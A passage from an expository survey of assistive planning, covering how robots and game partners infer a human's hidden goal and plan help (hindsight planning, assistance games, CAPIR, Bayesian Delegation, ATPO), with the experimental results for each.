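The 2017 paper reports the same experiment and two new ones. In one of the new experiments, 23 able-bodied people used a joystick-operated robot arm to spear one of three bites of food, and the researchers analysed results from 22 of them. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so participants had to press a button to switch between three modes. Everyone made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, blending, hindsight planning, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

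Blending did poorly because the person had to do the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, before moving it towards any particular bite. Until then the robot could not tell which bite they wanted, and it took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help. With hindsight planning, the robot could turn the fork without knowing the goal, because every bite required the same turn, and the whole attempt took an average of 18.5 seconds.

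People were significantly faster with hindsight planning than with blending or no assistance. They also succeeded more often, although the advantage over blending was barely significant. Eight of the 22 never switched modes. This time participants ranked hindsight planning above blending. Full autonomy was faster still, but some people complained that it ignored the bite they wanted.

In the other new experiment, the person and the robot had separate bodies. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The predict-then-act robot chose a box when its confidence in the person's target reached 50%, then stopped tracking the person until it had finished. The hindsight robot kept adjusting its actions, and a third robot followed a fixed random order. The researchers recruited 28 people and analysed results from 26.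 They counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's.

| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the robot's work | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for the whole task | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight planning avoided every collision, but the whole task took longer, partly because the other two robots used a more efficient motion planner. Participants' ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, and the method made no further difference.

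### Planning for the person's reaction

All of these robots assume that people pursue their goals as if the robot were not there. In practice, people adjust. A driver brakes when a car starts to merge in front of them, and a robot that expects this can plan differently. Dragan describes a way to include the reaction in the plan. If *u*<sub>R</sub> is a sequence of actions for the robot and *u*<sub>H</sub> one for the person, the robot solves two problems, one inside the other:

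*u*<sub>H</sub>\*(*u*<sub>R</sub>) = the *u*<sub>H</sub> that maximises *R*<sub>H</sub>(*u*<sub>R</sub>, *u*<sub>H</sub>)

*u*<sub>R</sub>\* = the *u*<sub>R</sub> that maximises *R*<sub>R</sub>(*u*<sub>R</sub>, *u*<sub>H</sub>\*(*u*<sub>R</sub>))

The robot scores each plan it considers by first working out the person's best response to it. It then takes the first action of the highest-scoring plan, observes what happens and plans again.

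Dragan and her collaborators applied this to a self-driving car, after estimating the other drivers' reward with inverse reinforcement learning. The car merged in front of drivers who had room to slow down. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly to let someone else go first, a signal nobody had programmed. In a driving simulator with human participants, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated people as moving obstacles. That reward was the car's own, so the result does not show that the other drivers were better off.

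The same method can help the person directly. People often take a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, then have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that anticipates this can hold out the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works for placing it on the shelf.

The car can also use people's reactions to learn about them, which a hindsight planner would never do. Dragan adds a bonus to the car's reward:

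*λ* × (*H*(*b*) − E[*H*(*b′*)])

*H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is, so the bonus grows with the uncertainty the car expects to remove. The bonus makes the car edge towards another driver's lane to learn whether the driver is attentive, since an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one will carry on. A full POMDP solution would balance learning and driving correctly, but it is too hard to compute here, so the developer sets the balance by choosing *λ*.

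People may respond to a robot by changing their goal as well as their movements. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes robots that plan for this. In its model, people remember only the last few moves and may switch to the plan that the robot seems to be following. The probability of switching, called the person's *adaptability* (*α*), varies from person to person. The robot treats *α* as hidden and keeps a belief about its value.

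*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers towards one of two goals. Suppose the person prefers the bottle on the left, but the robot's reward favours the one on the right because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot starts by moving straight ahead. If the person keeps pushing left, lower values of *α* become more likely and the robot gives way. If the person starts to follow the robot's motion, the robot leads them to the right. A simulated user with an *α* of 0 reached the left bottle, and one with an *α* of 0.75 reached the right.

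In an experiment with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that this robot achieved better team performance than one that always followed the person's preference, and people trusted the two about equally. They measured performance by the robot's reward, which the developer supplied, so a robot that always went to its own preferred goal scored highest by definition, but people trusted it less. The first robot's approach therefore makes sense when the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as the weight of a bottle, but is a poor fit when the aim is to satisfy the person's preference.

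### Assistance games: when people act to inform

People who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently to teach it. Dragan gives the example of a map with two equally valuable places. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so an observer learns nothing about the other. A teacher visits both so that the observer learns about each.

An *assistance game* includes this possibility in the planning problem. The person and the robot share a reward function with a parameter *θ*, the goal, which only the person knows. Both know the dynamics, the possible values of *θ*, the reward for each, and the starting probabilities. In each round, the person acts, then the robot sees the action and responds. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected total reward. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and what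 the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy. Researchers call the person's behaviour *pedagogic* when it is partly meant to inform the robot, and the robot's behaviour *pragmatic* when the robot takes that intent into account in interpreting the person's actions.

Assistance games are usually too hard to solve during an interaction. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which one round of reasoning about each other is enough. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, starting from a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

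A person who ignores the robot and wants shape A will place a block at the side. One who wants B is equally likely to choose the side or the top. If the robot's starting belief in A is *b*, Bayes' rule raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*) when the person chooses the side. A starting belief of 0.20 rises to 0.33, so the robot still puts the next block on top and completes shape B. If the person had put the block on top, the robot would have been even surer of B. Someone who wants A therefore has no move that will get it, even if the robot assumes the person is more rational.

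The proposed robot models the person as anticipating its response. It does this by modeling someone who works with a simpler robot, which interprets actions literally and sometimes makes mistakes. A person who wants B would foresee that placing a block at the side might lead the simpler robot to place another there. If the simpler robot has a *β* of 1, placing a block on top is worth about 1.76 to this person and placing it at the side about 1.32. For a person who wants A, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24. The best move is now the top for B and the side for A. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the proposed robot therefore treats a block at the side as certain evidence of A.

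Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this gives the best possible play for the rest of the game under two conditions. The best moves for different goals must not overlap, and none of them may leave the team worse off than a team in which both players already knew the goal. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals, the number of human actions and the number of robot actions. It is fast for two shapes but infeasible for the 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in *AssistanceZero*.

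The result assumes that the person knows the rules, the rewards and the robot's current belief, and predicts how the simpler robot would react to each move. The robot must also rely on the person having done so. The person's advantage from signalling can also be tiny. When the starting belief in A is below one third, this advantage shrinks exponentially as the simpler robot becomes more reliable, so the person must be extremely precise to notice it. The paper contains calculations for the block example but no experiment with people.

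A person who doesn't think about signalling could do worse with this robot. If they want shape B, they will put their block at the side about half the time, since either position suits them. The pragmatic robot would take this as proof that they want A and place another block at the side. With a starting belief of 0.20 in A, a robot that interpreted the move literally would have completed B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised concerns about this sensitivity, but reply that the pragmatic robot at least gives the person a way to obtain either shape, whatever its starting belief.

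### Steering towards revealing choices

The blocks example works because the person can immediately choose an action that reveals their goal. In cooking, many recipes begin with the same steps, so a person's actions may reveal little about which recipe they are making for some time. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues propose that the robot should help the person reach the point where the recipes diverge sooner.

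They call a state a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things next. The kitchen junction is one, since a person going to the pot turns left and a person going to the shelf turns right. The corridor leading up to it is not. To measure how revealing a state *s* is after a history of actions *h*, the method adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

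*M*(*s*, *h*) = Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *D*(*π*<sub>*i*</sub>(· | *s*, *h*), *π*<sub>*j*</sub>(· | *s*, *h*))

Here *π*<sub>*i*</sub> gives the probabilities of the person's next action under goal *i*, averaged over the known ways of reaching that goal, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A state is a critical decision point if the total exceeds a threshold.

The robot repeats four steps on each turn:

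1. It updates its belief about the goal from the person's latest action.
2. It builds a tree of possible futures in which the robot and the person alternate. It expects the person to act according to the goal that it currently considers most likely.
3. It scores the end of each branch. One part of the score favours robot actions that are useful for many goals, and the other favours futures that would change its belief about the goal.
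4. It takes the first action on the best branch, watches the person's response and starts again.

The two parts of the score support each other, because when the robot takes over the jobs that many recipes share, it leaves the person with jobs specific to their own recipe. Suppose the ingredients so far would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients and leaves the kale to the person, who reveals the dish by putting the kale in a bowl or a pan.

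Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothies and stew, with three simulated sessions per recipe. As in the group's earlier work on changing goals, a neural network estimated the probability of each recipe. In this study, it identified 83.86% of held-out examples correctly. The robot looked four moves ahead, considering only the five most likely actions at each point. It gave the informative part of the score ten times the weight of the other part.

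A session without wasted steps took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many more steps each method needed in simulation and in two demonstrations with a real robot arm.

| Method | Extra steps in simulation (average) | Kale and tomato smoothie, real robot | Nut and chocolate parfait, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
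| Decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The information-gain method, adapted from the one Dragan describes for driving, is meant to narrow the list of recipes quickly, which led it to fetch an onion for someone making a smoothie. The method without history ignores what has already happened, so it combines moves that don't fit any one recipe. Bayesian Delegation, which infers the task each partner is working on, updated its belief but did not choose actions to make the person's next action more revealing.

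The new method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of a session and its last wrong guess around the middle. Both parts of the score contributed to this. The robot guessed well but wasted steps when it used only the preference for widely useful actions, and it wasted fewer steps but guessed poorly when it used only the informative part.

The size of the advantage warrants some caution because the researchers had to adapt Bayesian Delegation, which assumes that both partners act at the same time, and let it look only two moves ahead. They also did not include a hindsight planner, so the experiment cannot show how much the steering adds beyond averaging over the recipes.

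The kitchen also made inference unusually easy. Its rules were known and deterministic, the robot could see everything relevant, and it had a complete list of recipes with valid ways to make each one. The simulated people made no mistakes and never changed their minds. They also had to act on every turn and could not repeat an action, so the robot could use up the general jobs and leave only those that revealed the person's goal, which a real cook could avoid by pausing.

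The real-robot tests covered only those two recipes, with one of the researchers as the partner. The researcher described each action aloud, and software matched the description to a known action, so the system did not have to recognise cooking actions from video.

The same idea worked in a game of hide-and-seek with a robot seeker, where the hider was often out of sight. The researchers calculated the decision points on the map in advance. The seeker drove the hider towards one of them by showing itself, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. In a laboratory, with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took an average of 27 time steps to catch it. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only chased the hider took 24 steps longer. Here too, the hider followed routes from a list that the seeker had.

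### The best case for supplying the model

All of these planners need someone to describe the task beforehand, which is reasonable in some settings. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in assembly work, tolerances and completion times are well defined, while individual mechanics decide many details of how to do the job. A developer can write down the fixed parts and let the robot infer the mechanic's preference. The 30 recipes in the cooking study likewise share a small set of actions, such as gathering, pouring, mixing and blending, whose effects are easy to specify.

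A supplied model also reduces the need to record people at work. Javdani and colleagues wrote their cost formula by hand, and their robot helped people it had never observed. The cooking system's neural network needed 300,000 examples, but a computer could generate them all from the recipes.

The strongest argument for a supplied model may be that developers can inspect the robot's reasoning when something goes wrong. In the grasping study, Javdani and colleagues could calculate what the robot would have done if it had known the person's goal, which let them distinguish a wrong guess about the goal from a badly chosen cost function. In the feeding study, they traced some misses to small errors in locating the food. When people tried to correct these errors, the robot made them worse by pulling the fork back to the wrong spot. They proposed reducing the assistance in such cases and adding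 the effort of turning the fork and switching modes to the cost function. A developer could make either change without collecting new data or retraining the robot.

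## With a supplied model: computer-game partners that plan with the game's rules

Most of the environment model for a computer game already exists, whereas a developer building a helper for a real kitchen has to write one from scratch. The game program contains the exact dynamics, keeps the full state in memory and can simulate the result of any move. The scoring rules supply the reward, and a level often has only a few goals that a player could have. A game partner's developer still has to add a partner model, because the game's code does not describe how people play.

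Developers have usually scripted the characters that help a player, specifying what to do in each situation they expect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such characters can behave badly in situations that nobody foresaw. A planner works out its actions from the rules of the game, so it can respond to any situation the rules allow.

### The hidden-goal problem

Two early planners for game partners, CAPIR and POMCoP, extend the model of assistance that Fern and colleagues call a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. This model is a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, with the same states and actions. The person's goal determines which problem the helper faces, but the helper cannot see the goal. If it knew the goal, it could find its best policy by treating the person's responses as part of the dynamics.

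Fern and colleagues prove a limit on how many times the person will refuse help in a simplified version of the problem, in which wrong help does no harm and the person always accepts help that suits their goal. The helper offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their starting probabilities. Each time the person refuses and does something else, at most half of the remaining probability is left. If the offered action suited at least half, the refusal rules out those goals. If it suited less than half, so did every other action, including the one the person took, and taking that action rules out the goals it doesn't suit. A person whose goal has a starting probability of *p* therefore refuses at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) times, however long the task is. With eight equally likely goals, the limit is three.

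They also tested helpers with 12 computer science students in two small games. In one, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door before each move. The helper could open a door in advance after each of the player's actions. Two versions of the helper reduced the player's actions by 51% and 55%, compared with the minimum the player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper given the goal would have saved 78%.

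In the other game, the player cooked one of eight dishes. The helper could fetch, mix and heat ingredients but could not pour them, because pouring was irreversible. A helper using hindsight planning saved 54% of the player's actions. Another version, which assumed it would act once and the player would then finish alone, saved 64%. The hindsight version tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest, probably because it assumed it would know the goal on the next turn and so calculated that waiting would lose little.

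Looking further ahead helped only a little. In simulated rounds of the door game, searching three moves deep raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, deeper search made no significant difference.

### CAPIR: splitting a level into subtasks

The door game has only 245 states, so a computer can solve it exactly. Collaborative Ghostbuster, in which a dog herds ghosts towards the player, has about ten billion states when there are 100 positions and three ghosts. Nguyen and colleagues built CAPIR (Collaborative Action Planner with Intention Recognition) to avoid solving such a large problem as a whole.

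CAPIR treats each ghost as a separate subtask whose state contains only the player, the dog and that ghost. With 100 positions, each subtask has a million states, so three ghosts require three million. A fourth ghost would add another million, whereas it would multiply the number of states by 100 if the game were not split into subtasks.

Before play begins, CAPIR solves each subtask by *value iteration*, which gives every state a provisional value and then repeatedly recalculates it from the rewards and the values of possible next states until the values stop changing noticeably. This produces a table *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>D</sub>) giving the value, in each state, of each pair of moves by the player and the dog for catching ghost *i*.

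During play, CAPIR uses these tables to interpret the player's moves:

P(*a*<sub>H</sub> | *i*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∝ exp(max<sub>*a*<sub>D</sub></sub> *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>D</sub>))

This is the noisily rational model adapted for a team. It scores each of the player's moves as if the dog will make the best matching move, so it assumes that the player understands how the dog can help.

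Players often switch from one ghost to another, so CAPIR adjusts its belief before each update. In the paper's example, a player has an 80% chance of staying with the current ghost and a 20% chance of switching. Suppose the dog's belief in three ghosts is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If switches are equally likely to go to either of the other ghosts, the adjusted beliefs are 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. The player then makes a move that is three times as likely for someone chasing the second ghost as for someone chasing either of the others. After an update by Bayes' rule, the beliefs are 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. A second such move makes the second ghost the most likely target, at 0.59. Without the adjustment, it would take three such moves. A developer can also set unequal switching probabilities, for example if the player has to catch the ghosts in a particular order.

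CAPIR then uses the hindsight rule to choose the dog's move from the same tables. The amount of calculation during play grows only with the square of the number of subtasks, so the dog can respond in real time.

The division works best when the subtasks barely affect one another. Each table leaves out the other ghosts, so the dog cannot plan to drive two of them into the same corner.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPIR with 20 graduate students on five levels, each with three ghosts. The ghosts usually fled from anyone within four steps, and the player could hit them only from three steps away. The students played each level twice, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with a researcher controlling it, without knowing which was which.

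On the first three levels, teams with CAPIR finished in about the same time as teams with the human expert. The students rated CAPIR's dog as equal to or better than the expert's more than half of the time. The fourth level took longer with CAPIR because one path seemed to lead towards all three ghosts, and the dog needed several turns to work out which ghost the player wanted. On the fifth level, which was larger but less ambiguous, teams with CAPIR took 4.3% longer on average.

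An experienced human is a demanding standard, but the experiment does not show how much tracking the player's intentions contributed, because the researchers did not formally compare the dog with one that had the same tables but ignored the player's moves. They did try uncooperative dogs, such as one that moved at random, and found that winning then depended on luck.

### POMCoP: planning to reduce uncertainty

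CAPIR's dog has no reason to seek evidence on the confusing fourth level, because the hindsight rule gives evidence no value. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) described a game partner that plans over its beliefs as well as the state of the game. It predicts how each action would change its beliefs about the player's intentions, so it can choose an action that will reveal those intentions or one that limits the harm from a wrong guess. On a level like the fourth, such a dog could wait where the paths to the ghosts separate.

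Planning over beliefs takes much more computation, so Macindoe's doctoral thesis explores approximations for several video games. One is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many games from the present position and most often tries the moves that have gone well so far. The method suits games because it needs only a program that can produce the next state, which the game already provides. The thesis also lets the partner send messages to the player as one of its possible actions, so it can weigh sending a message against making a useful move.

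### Overcooked and Bayesian Delegation

Each ghost in CAPIR's game is a separate job that both partners work on together. But two cooks can either share a job or do different ones. In Overcooked, a 2016 video game from Ghost Town Games, players prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. Researchers use simplified versions of the game on a grid.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built one such version in *Too many cooks*. On each turn, all the cooks simultaneously move one square or stay still, and two cooks cannot occupy the same square. A cook can carry one object, chops food by taking it to a knife, and passes things by leaving them on a counter. The team has 100 turns to deliver everything the recipe requires. The easiest recipe is a plated chopped tomato, another adds a separate plate of lettuce, and the third combines both in a salad. One kitchen is open, another has a narrow gap between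 its halves, and the third has a counter that confines each cook to one side.

Their method, *Bayesian Delegation*, maintains a probability for each possible *allocation* of subtasks to cooks. With two cooks and two available subtasks, such as chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, there are four allocations. In two of them the cooks work on different subtasks, and in the other two they work together on the same one.

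The starting belief comes from the rules of the kitchen. In *Too Many Cooks*, the journal version of the work, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain that the recipes are written in STRIPS, a planning language for stating what must be true before an action and what changes after it. A search through these descriptions finds the shortest ways to complete the dish and the subtasks they contain. An allocation gets zero probability if its subtasks cannot start yet, and a higher probability if they can be finished quickly. The method resets these probabilities whenever the available subtasks change.

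Each cook then updates the belief by inverse planning, multiplying the probabilities of all the cooks' moves under each allocation. Suppose a partner stands midway between a lettuce and a tomato in a corridor and steps towards the lettuce. The game gives a penalty of 1 for each turn and another 0.1 for moving, so a step in the wrong direction and the step back add 2.2. With the researchers' *β* of 1.3, the step is exp(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17, times as likely if the partner is going for the lettuce as if they are going for the tomato.

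The cook picks the most probable allocation of subtasks and plans its own part. It acts on this single guess, whereas CAPIR averages over the possible allocations. If the partner has a different subtask, the cook predicts the partner's movements and finds a route that avoids them. If they share a subtask, the cook imagines a single planner controlling both of them and carries out the moves assigned to itself. This lets two cooks on opposite sides of a counter pass a tomato across without communicating.

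### How well Bayesian Delegation worked

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The *fixed-belief* cook had the same starting beliefs but never updated them from its partners' moves. The *uniform-start* cook updated its beliefs but started by treating all valid allocations as equally likely. The *divide-only* cook never shared a subtask, and the *greedy* cook did whatever it could finish soonest.

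The table gives the average number of turns for teams of identical cooks and for pairs that combined two different methods. The last column gives the correlation between each method's beliefs and human judgements.

| Method | Two identical cooks | Three identical cooks | Paired with other methods | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 | 0.78 |
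| Fixed-belief | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 0.69 |
| Uniform-start | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 0.69 |
| Divide-only | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 | 0.56 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 0.17 |

Bayesian Delegation did best throughout, but the fixed-belief cook was only 2.3 turns slower in a team of two. Much of the benefit came from knowing the recipe and which subtasks were quick, not from watching the partner. Watching mattered more with three cooks, where the gap grew to 6.8 turns. It also mattered for the salad in the divided kitchen, because neither cook could assemble it alone and they had to settle on one of three possible orders. Cooks that did not learn from each other could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put theirs down.

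The averages for mixed pairs understate Bayesian Delegation's advantage, because each of the other four methods had it as a partner and it was never paired with itself. For example, a Bayesian Delegation cook and a greedy cook took 58.9 turns, while two greedy cooks took 71.1. A uniform-start cook with a greedy partner took nearly as few, at 60.7.

To compare the method with people, the researchers showed six scenes of two cooks at work to 60 participants recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 45 who passed a comprehension check. Each person made 51 judgements about which subtasks the cooks were doing, alone or together. The researchers chose the value of *β* that best fitted these judgements, so the correlation of 0.78 is not entirely a prediction. The participants also only watched the cooks and never cooked with one. The experiment shows that the method interprets behaviour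 somewhat as people do, but it is weaker evidence of a good partner than CAPIR's trials with human players.

The recipes were also few and short. Ghose and colleagues argue that when many dishes share steps, Bayesian Delegation gives those steps too much weight, which spreads its belief across too many goals.

### Limits of computation

Bayesian Delegation was far too slow for a live game. Wang and colleagues report that a simulation of at most 100 turns with two cooks took roughly three hours and up to 15 gigabytes of memory. They also tried standard methods for learning the whole task by trial and error, but none succeeded within their computing budget. Other researchers have since trained Overcooked agents this way.

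Better algorithms and more preparation can overcome this kind of limit, because the supplied rules already determine the answer and the computer only has to find it. CAPIR does its slow calculations before the game starts. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance (2025)* also calculates in advance for Overcooked-AI, another version of the game, in which the cooks make soup continuously. Its planner took about three minutes to compute compatible strategies for a robot and a person.

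A new level or recipe is usually a problem of this kind too. If a developer adds a dish that uses existing ingredients and actions, the search through the STRIPS descriptions can find its subtasks, and the planner can solve them without examples of people making the dish.

### Limits of knowledge

For a new game, somebody has to supply the rules. Large language models make this easier because they can read rules written in ordinary English. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination (2026)* describes a burrito-cooking game partner that combines a language model with a Bayesian belief about its teammate's role, such as preparing rice or serving. But the partner's instructions still list both recipes, the limit of one item per player and the steps for putting out a fire.

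Sometimes the helper knows the rules but cannot see everything. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, extended Bayesian Delegation to kitchens where new orders arrive during play and parts of the room are out of sight. Their agent keeps one belief about how tasks are allocated and another about the unseen objects. When it becomes too uncertain about the allocation, it sends a message describing the one it considers likely. A language model estimates how probable each message would be under each allocation, so the agent can use messages as evidence in Bayes' rule, as it does with moves.

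When the whole kitchen was visible, messages made little difference, because the agents could learn the same things by watching. In the partly hidden kitchens, agents that exchanged messages finished 18 turns sooner on average than those that did not. Groholski and colleagues ran each configuration only six times, in two layouts, and assumed that the agents knew every type of task in advance.

Hidden rules cause more serious trouble. Suppose that in a new kitchen the knives are blunt and cooks have to chop food in a machine by the door. A planner with the old rules would take its own lettuce to the knife and misread the intentions of a partner who carried one to the door. More computing time would not help, because the planner would still be using the wrong rules. If the helper can run the game's simulator, it can discover what the machine does through tree search, even without reading the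 code. Otherwise it has to learn from experience. Fern and colleagues consider learning the dynamics straightforward in most cases, although the helper takes longer to become useful.

They regard an unknown goal set as the harder problem, because a helper can observe states and actions but not goals. Their guarantee limits the number of refusals to at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*). This bound grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a helper that gives the true goal no probability has no guarantee.

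A developer can avoid this by listing everything, if that is possible. Fern and colleagues also built an assistant that suggests folders to a computer user. An earlier system considered only folders the user had opened before and the folders containing them. When the researchers gave some probability to all 226 folders, the average number of clicks in simulation fell from 1.37 to 1.32, and to 1.23 when the assistant also revised its suggestions after each click.

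Goals can also be open-ended even when the rules are fixed. In Ghose and colleagues' work on inferring goals from actions and language, the person may cook any meal that the ingredients and appliances allow, and begins by asking for something general, such as a sweet and healthy meal. The robot does not need a list of meals, but the researchers still supply the possible actions and their effects in a planning language, and assume that the robot can see the whole kitchen.

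In the Minecraft building game, a developer can describe what counts as a goal, but there are too many goals to plan for each one separately. That would take too much computation, though a method that samples likely goals might avoid this problem. But if a player wants something the description excludes, the method will never sample that goal.

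## Learning the missing parts and still planning

A developer who can describe only part of a task can let the helper learn the rest from data. The helper might learn the rewards, the partner model or some of the dynamics, then use them in the same inference and planning calculations as before. In practice, developers still supply a good deal, and what they supply varies by system.

### Learning the types of partner

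In 2015, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied a job in which people's preferences are hard to write down as rewards (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). An industrial robot holds a box while a person refinishes one side, and people differ in where they want the box and how they want it tilted. The researchers supplied the possible box positions, the robot's actions and their effects, and the features a reward could depend on. The system learned how many types of preference there were and a reward for each.

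Fifteen people gave demonstrations by choosing the actions of both partners. The system sorted the resulting action sequences into types without any labels. Each type is a table that gives the probability of each action given the one before it. The algorithm starts with random tables, assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most likely, and recalculates each table by counting the actions in its sequences. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Suppose one robot movement follows a particular hand movement with probability 0.8 in one table and 0.2 in another. A sequence in which this happens three times is then 64 times as likely under the first table, all else being equal.

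The researchers stopped adding types when another one would not make the groups much more uniform. This gave four types, which differed in whether the robot moved the box left or right and whether it tilted and lowered it. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward for each type, searching for feature weights that would make a planner behave like the demonstrators. The final planning problem is a POMDP in which the person's type is hidden. With 726 box positions and four types, it has 2,904 states, few enough for a standard solver to find a good approximate policy.

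The team tested the system with 36 new participants and analysed the results of 30. Each person worked with a robot that followed spoken commands, one that used rewards written by an expert, and one that used the learned rewards. The task took an average of 107.4, 111.4 and 102.8 seconds respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. Commands were faster from a position where a few simple movements were enough. The learned rewards were faster from two other positions, where some people struggled to work out how to turn the box.

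Participants found the robot with learned rewards more responsive than the one with the expert's rewards, even though the expert had revised those rewards several times. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this is because the algorithm grouped the demonstrators by their whole sequence of actions, while the expert grouped them by where they ended up. The researchers still specified by hand how a person's movements related to their type. The robot would also have to treat someone with a fifth kind of preference as one of the four types it knew.

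### Choosing from a library of models

Sometimes the helper does not know which rules apply. In the kitchen with blunt knives, for example, the helper could start with two models, one in which knives chop food and one in which only the machine by the door does, and work out from experience which is right.

*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) presents ATPO, a system that uses such a library for *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent joins teammates without a chance to agree on a plan first. ATPO observes only part of the state and none of its teammates' actions. Each model in its library is a complete POMDP for one combination of task and teammates, with the teammates' behaviour built into the dynamics. The researchers supply and solve these models in advance, so ATPO only has to learn which one applies.

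For each model *k*, ATPO keeps a belief *b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) about the state, and it also keeps a probability *p*(*k*) that the model is correct. After taking action *a* and observing *z*, it calculates

new *p*(*k*) ∝ *p*(*k*) × Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) P<sub>*k*</sub>(*y* | *x*, *a*) O<sub>*k*</sub>(*z* | *y*, *a*)

P<sub>*k*</sub> gives the probability of moving from state *x* to state *y*, and O<sub>*k*</sub> gives the probability of observing *z* in *y*. The sum is therefore the probability of the observation under model *k*. Suppose the two kitchen models start equally likely, and the helper sees chopped lettuce beside the door. If this had a probability of 0.05 under the old rules and 0.45 under the new rules, the probability of the new rules rises to 0.90.

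ATPO then averages the action probabilities of the stored policies, weighting each by *p*(*k*). Each policy may seek information about the state, but none accounts for uncertainty about the model, so ATPO does not deliberately test which model is correct.

The researchers tested 70 models in 11 domains, the largest with 4,831 states. ATPO scored between 84% and almost 100%, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0% and one that knows the task, the teammates and the full state scores 100%. On average, ATPO assigned the right model a probability of about 70% after 10 steps and 90% after 20. In a simple grid world, the score stayed above 70% as the library grew from 2 models to 32.

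These scores are not always evidence that identifying the model helped. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested an agent that followed a randomly chosen policy from the library at each step. It did as well as ATPO in Overcooked and in two of the mazes, where the policies were probably similar enough that the choice mattered little. But in the grid world it earned an average reward of 39.9, compared with 86.5 for ATPO.

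*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, compared ATPO with Fern and colleagues' assistant, which, unlike ATPO, observes its teammate's actions. In Overcooked, the two assistants made about the same number of soups, and both usually identified the teammate within 10 steps. All the teammates were computer programs with fixed strategies.

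Preparing a library takes a lot of computation. The largest models took an average of almost 12 hours each to solve. The grid-world models took 41 minutes each, so solving 32 of them one after another would take about 22 hours.

### Replacing the written models with records

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to write the models. The agent works with each known team on each known task and records its own actions and observations. A neural network with memory then learns to identify the team and task from a partial record. Its output replaces *p*(*k*), and the agent averages its stored policies as ATPO does.

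This method needs no hand-written tables of dynamics or observation probabilities, and the records never contain the full state or the teammates' actions. It therefore works in much larger worlds. The researchers tested it on two grid games with up to 970,200 states, in which the agent saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself.

The agent still needs practice with every team and task it might meet, a correct label for each record, and a reward signal to learn a policy from for each combination of team and task. It cannot recognise a combination that is missing from its training. It also plans less than ATPO. One set of its policies was trained with a method that learns a model of the world and another by trial and error alone, so the second version never plans with an explicit model.

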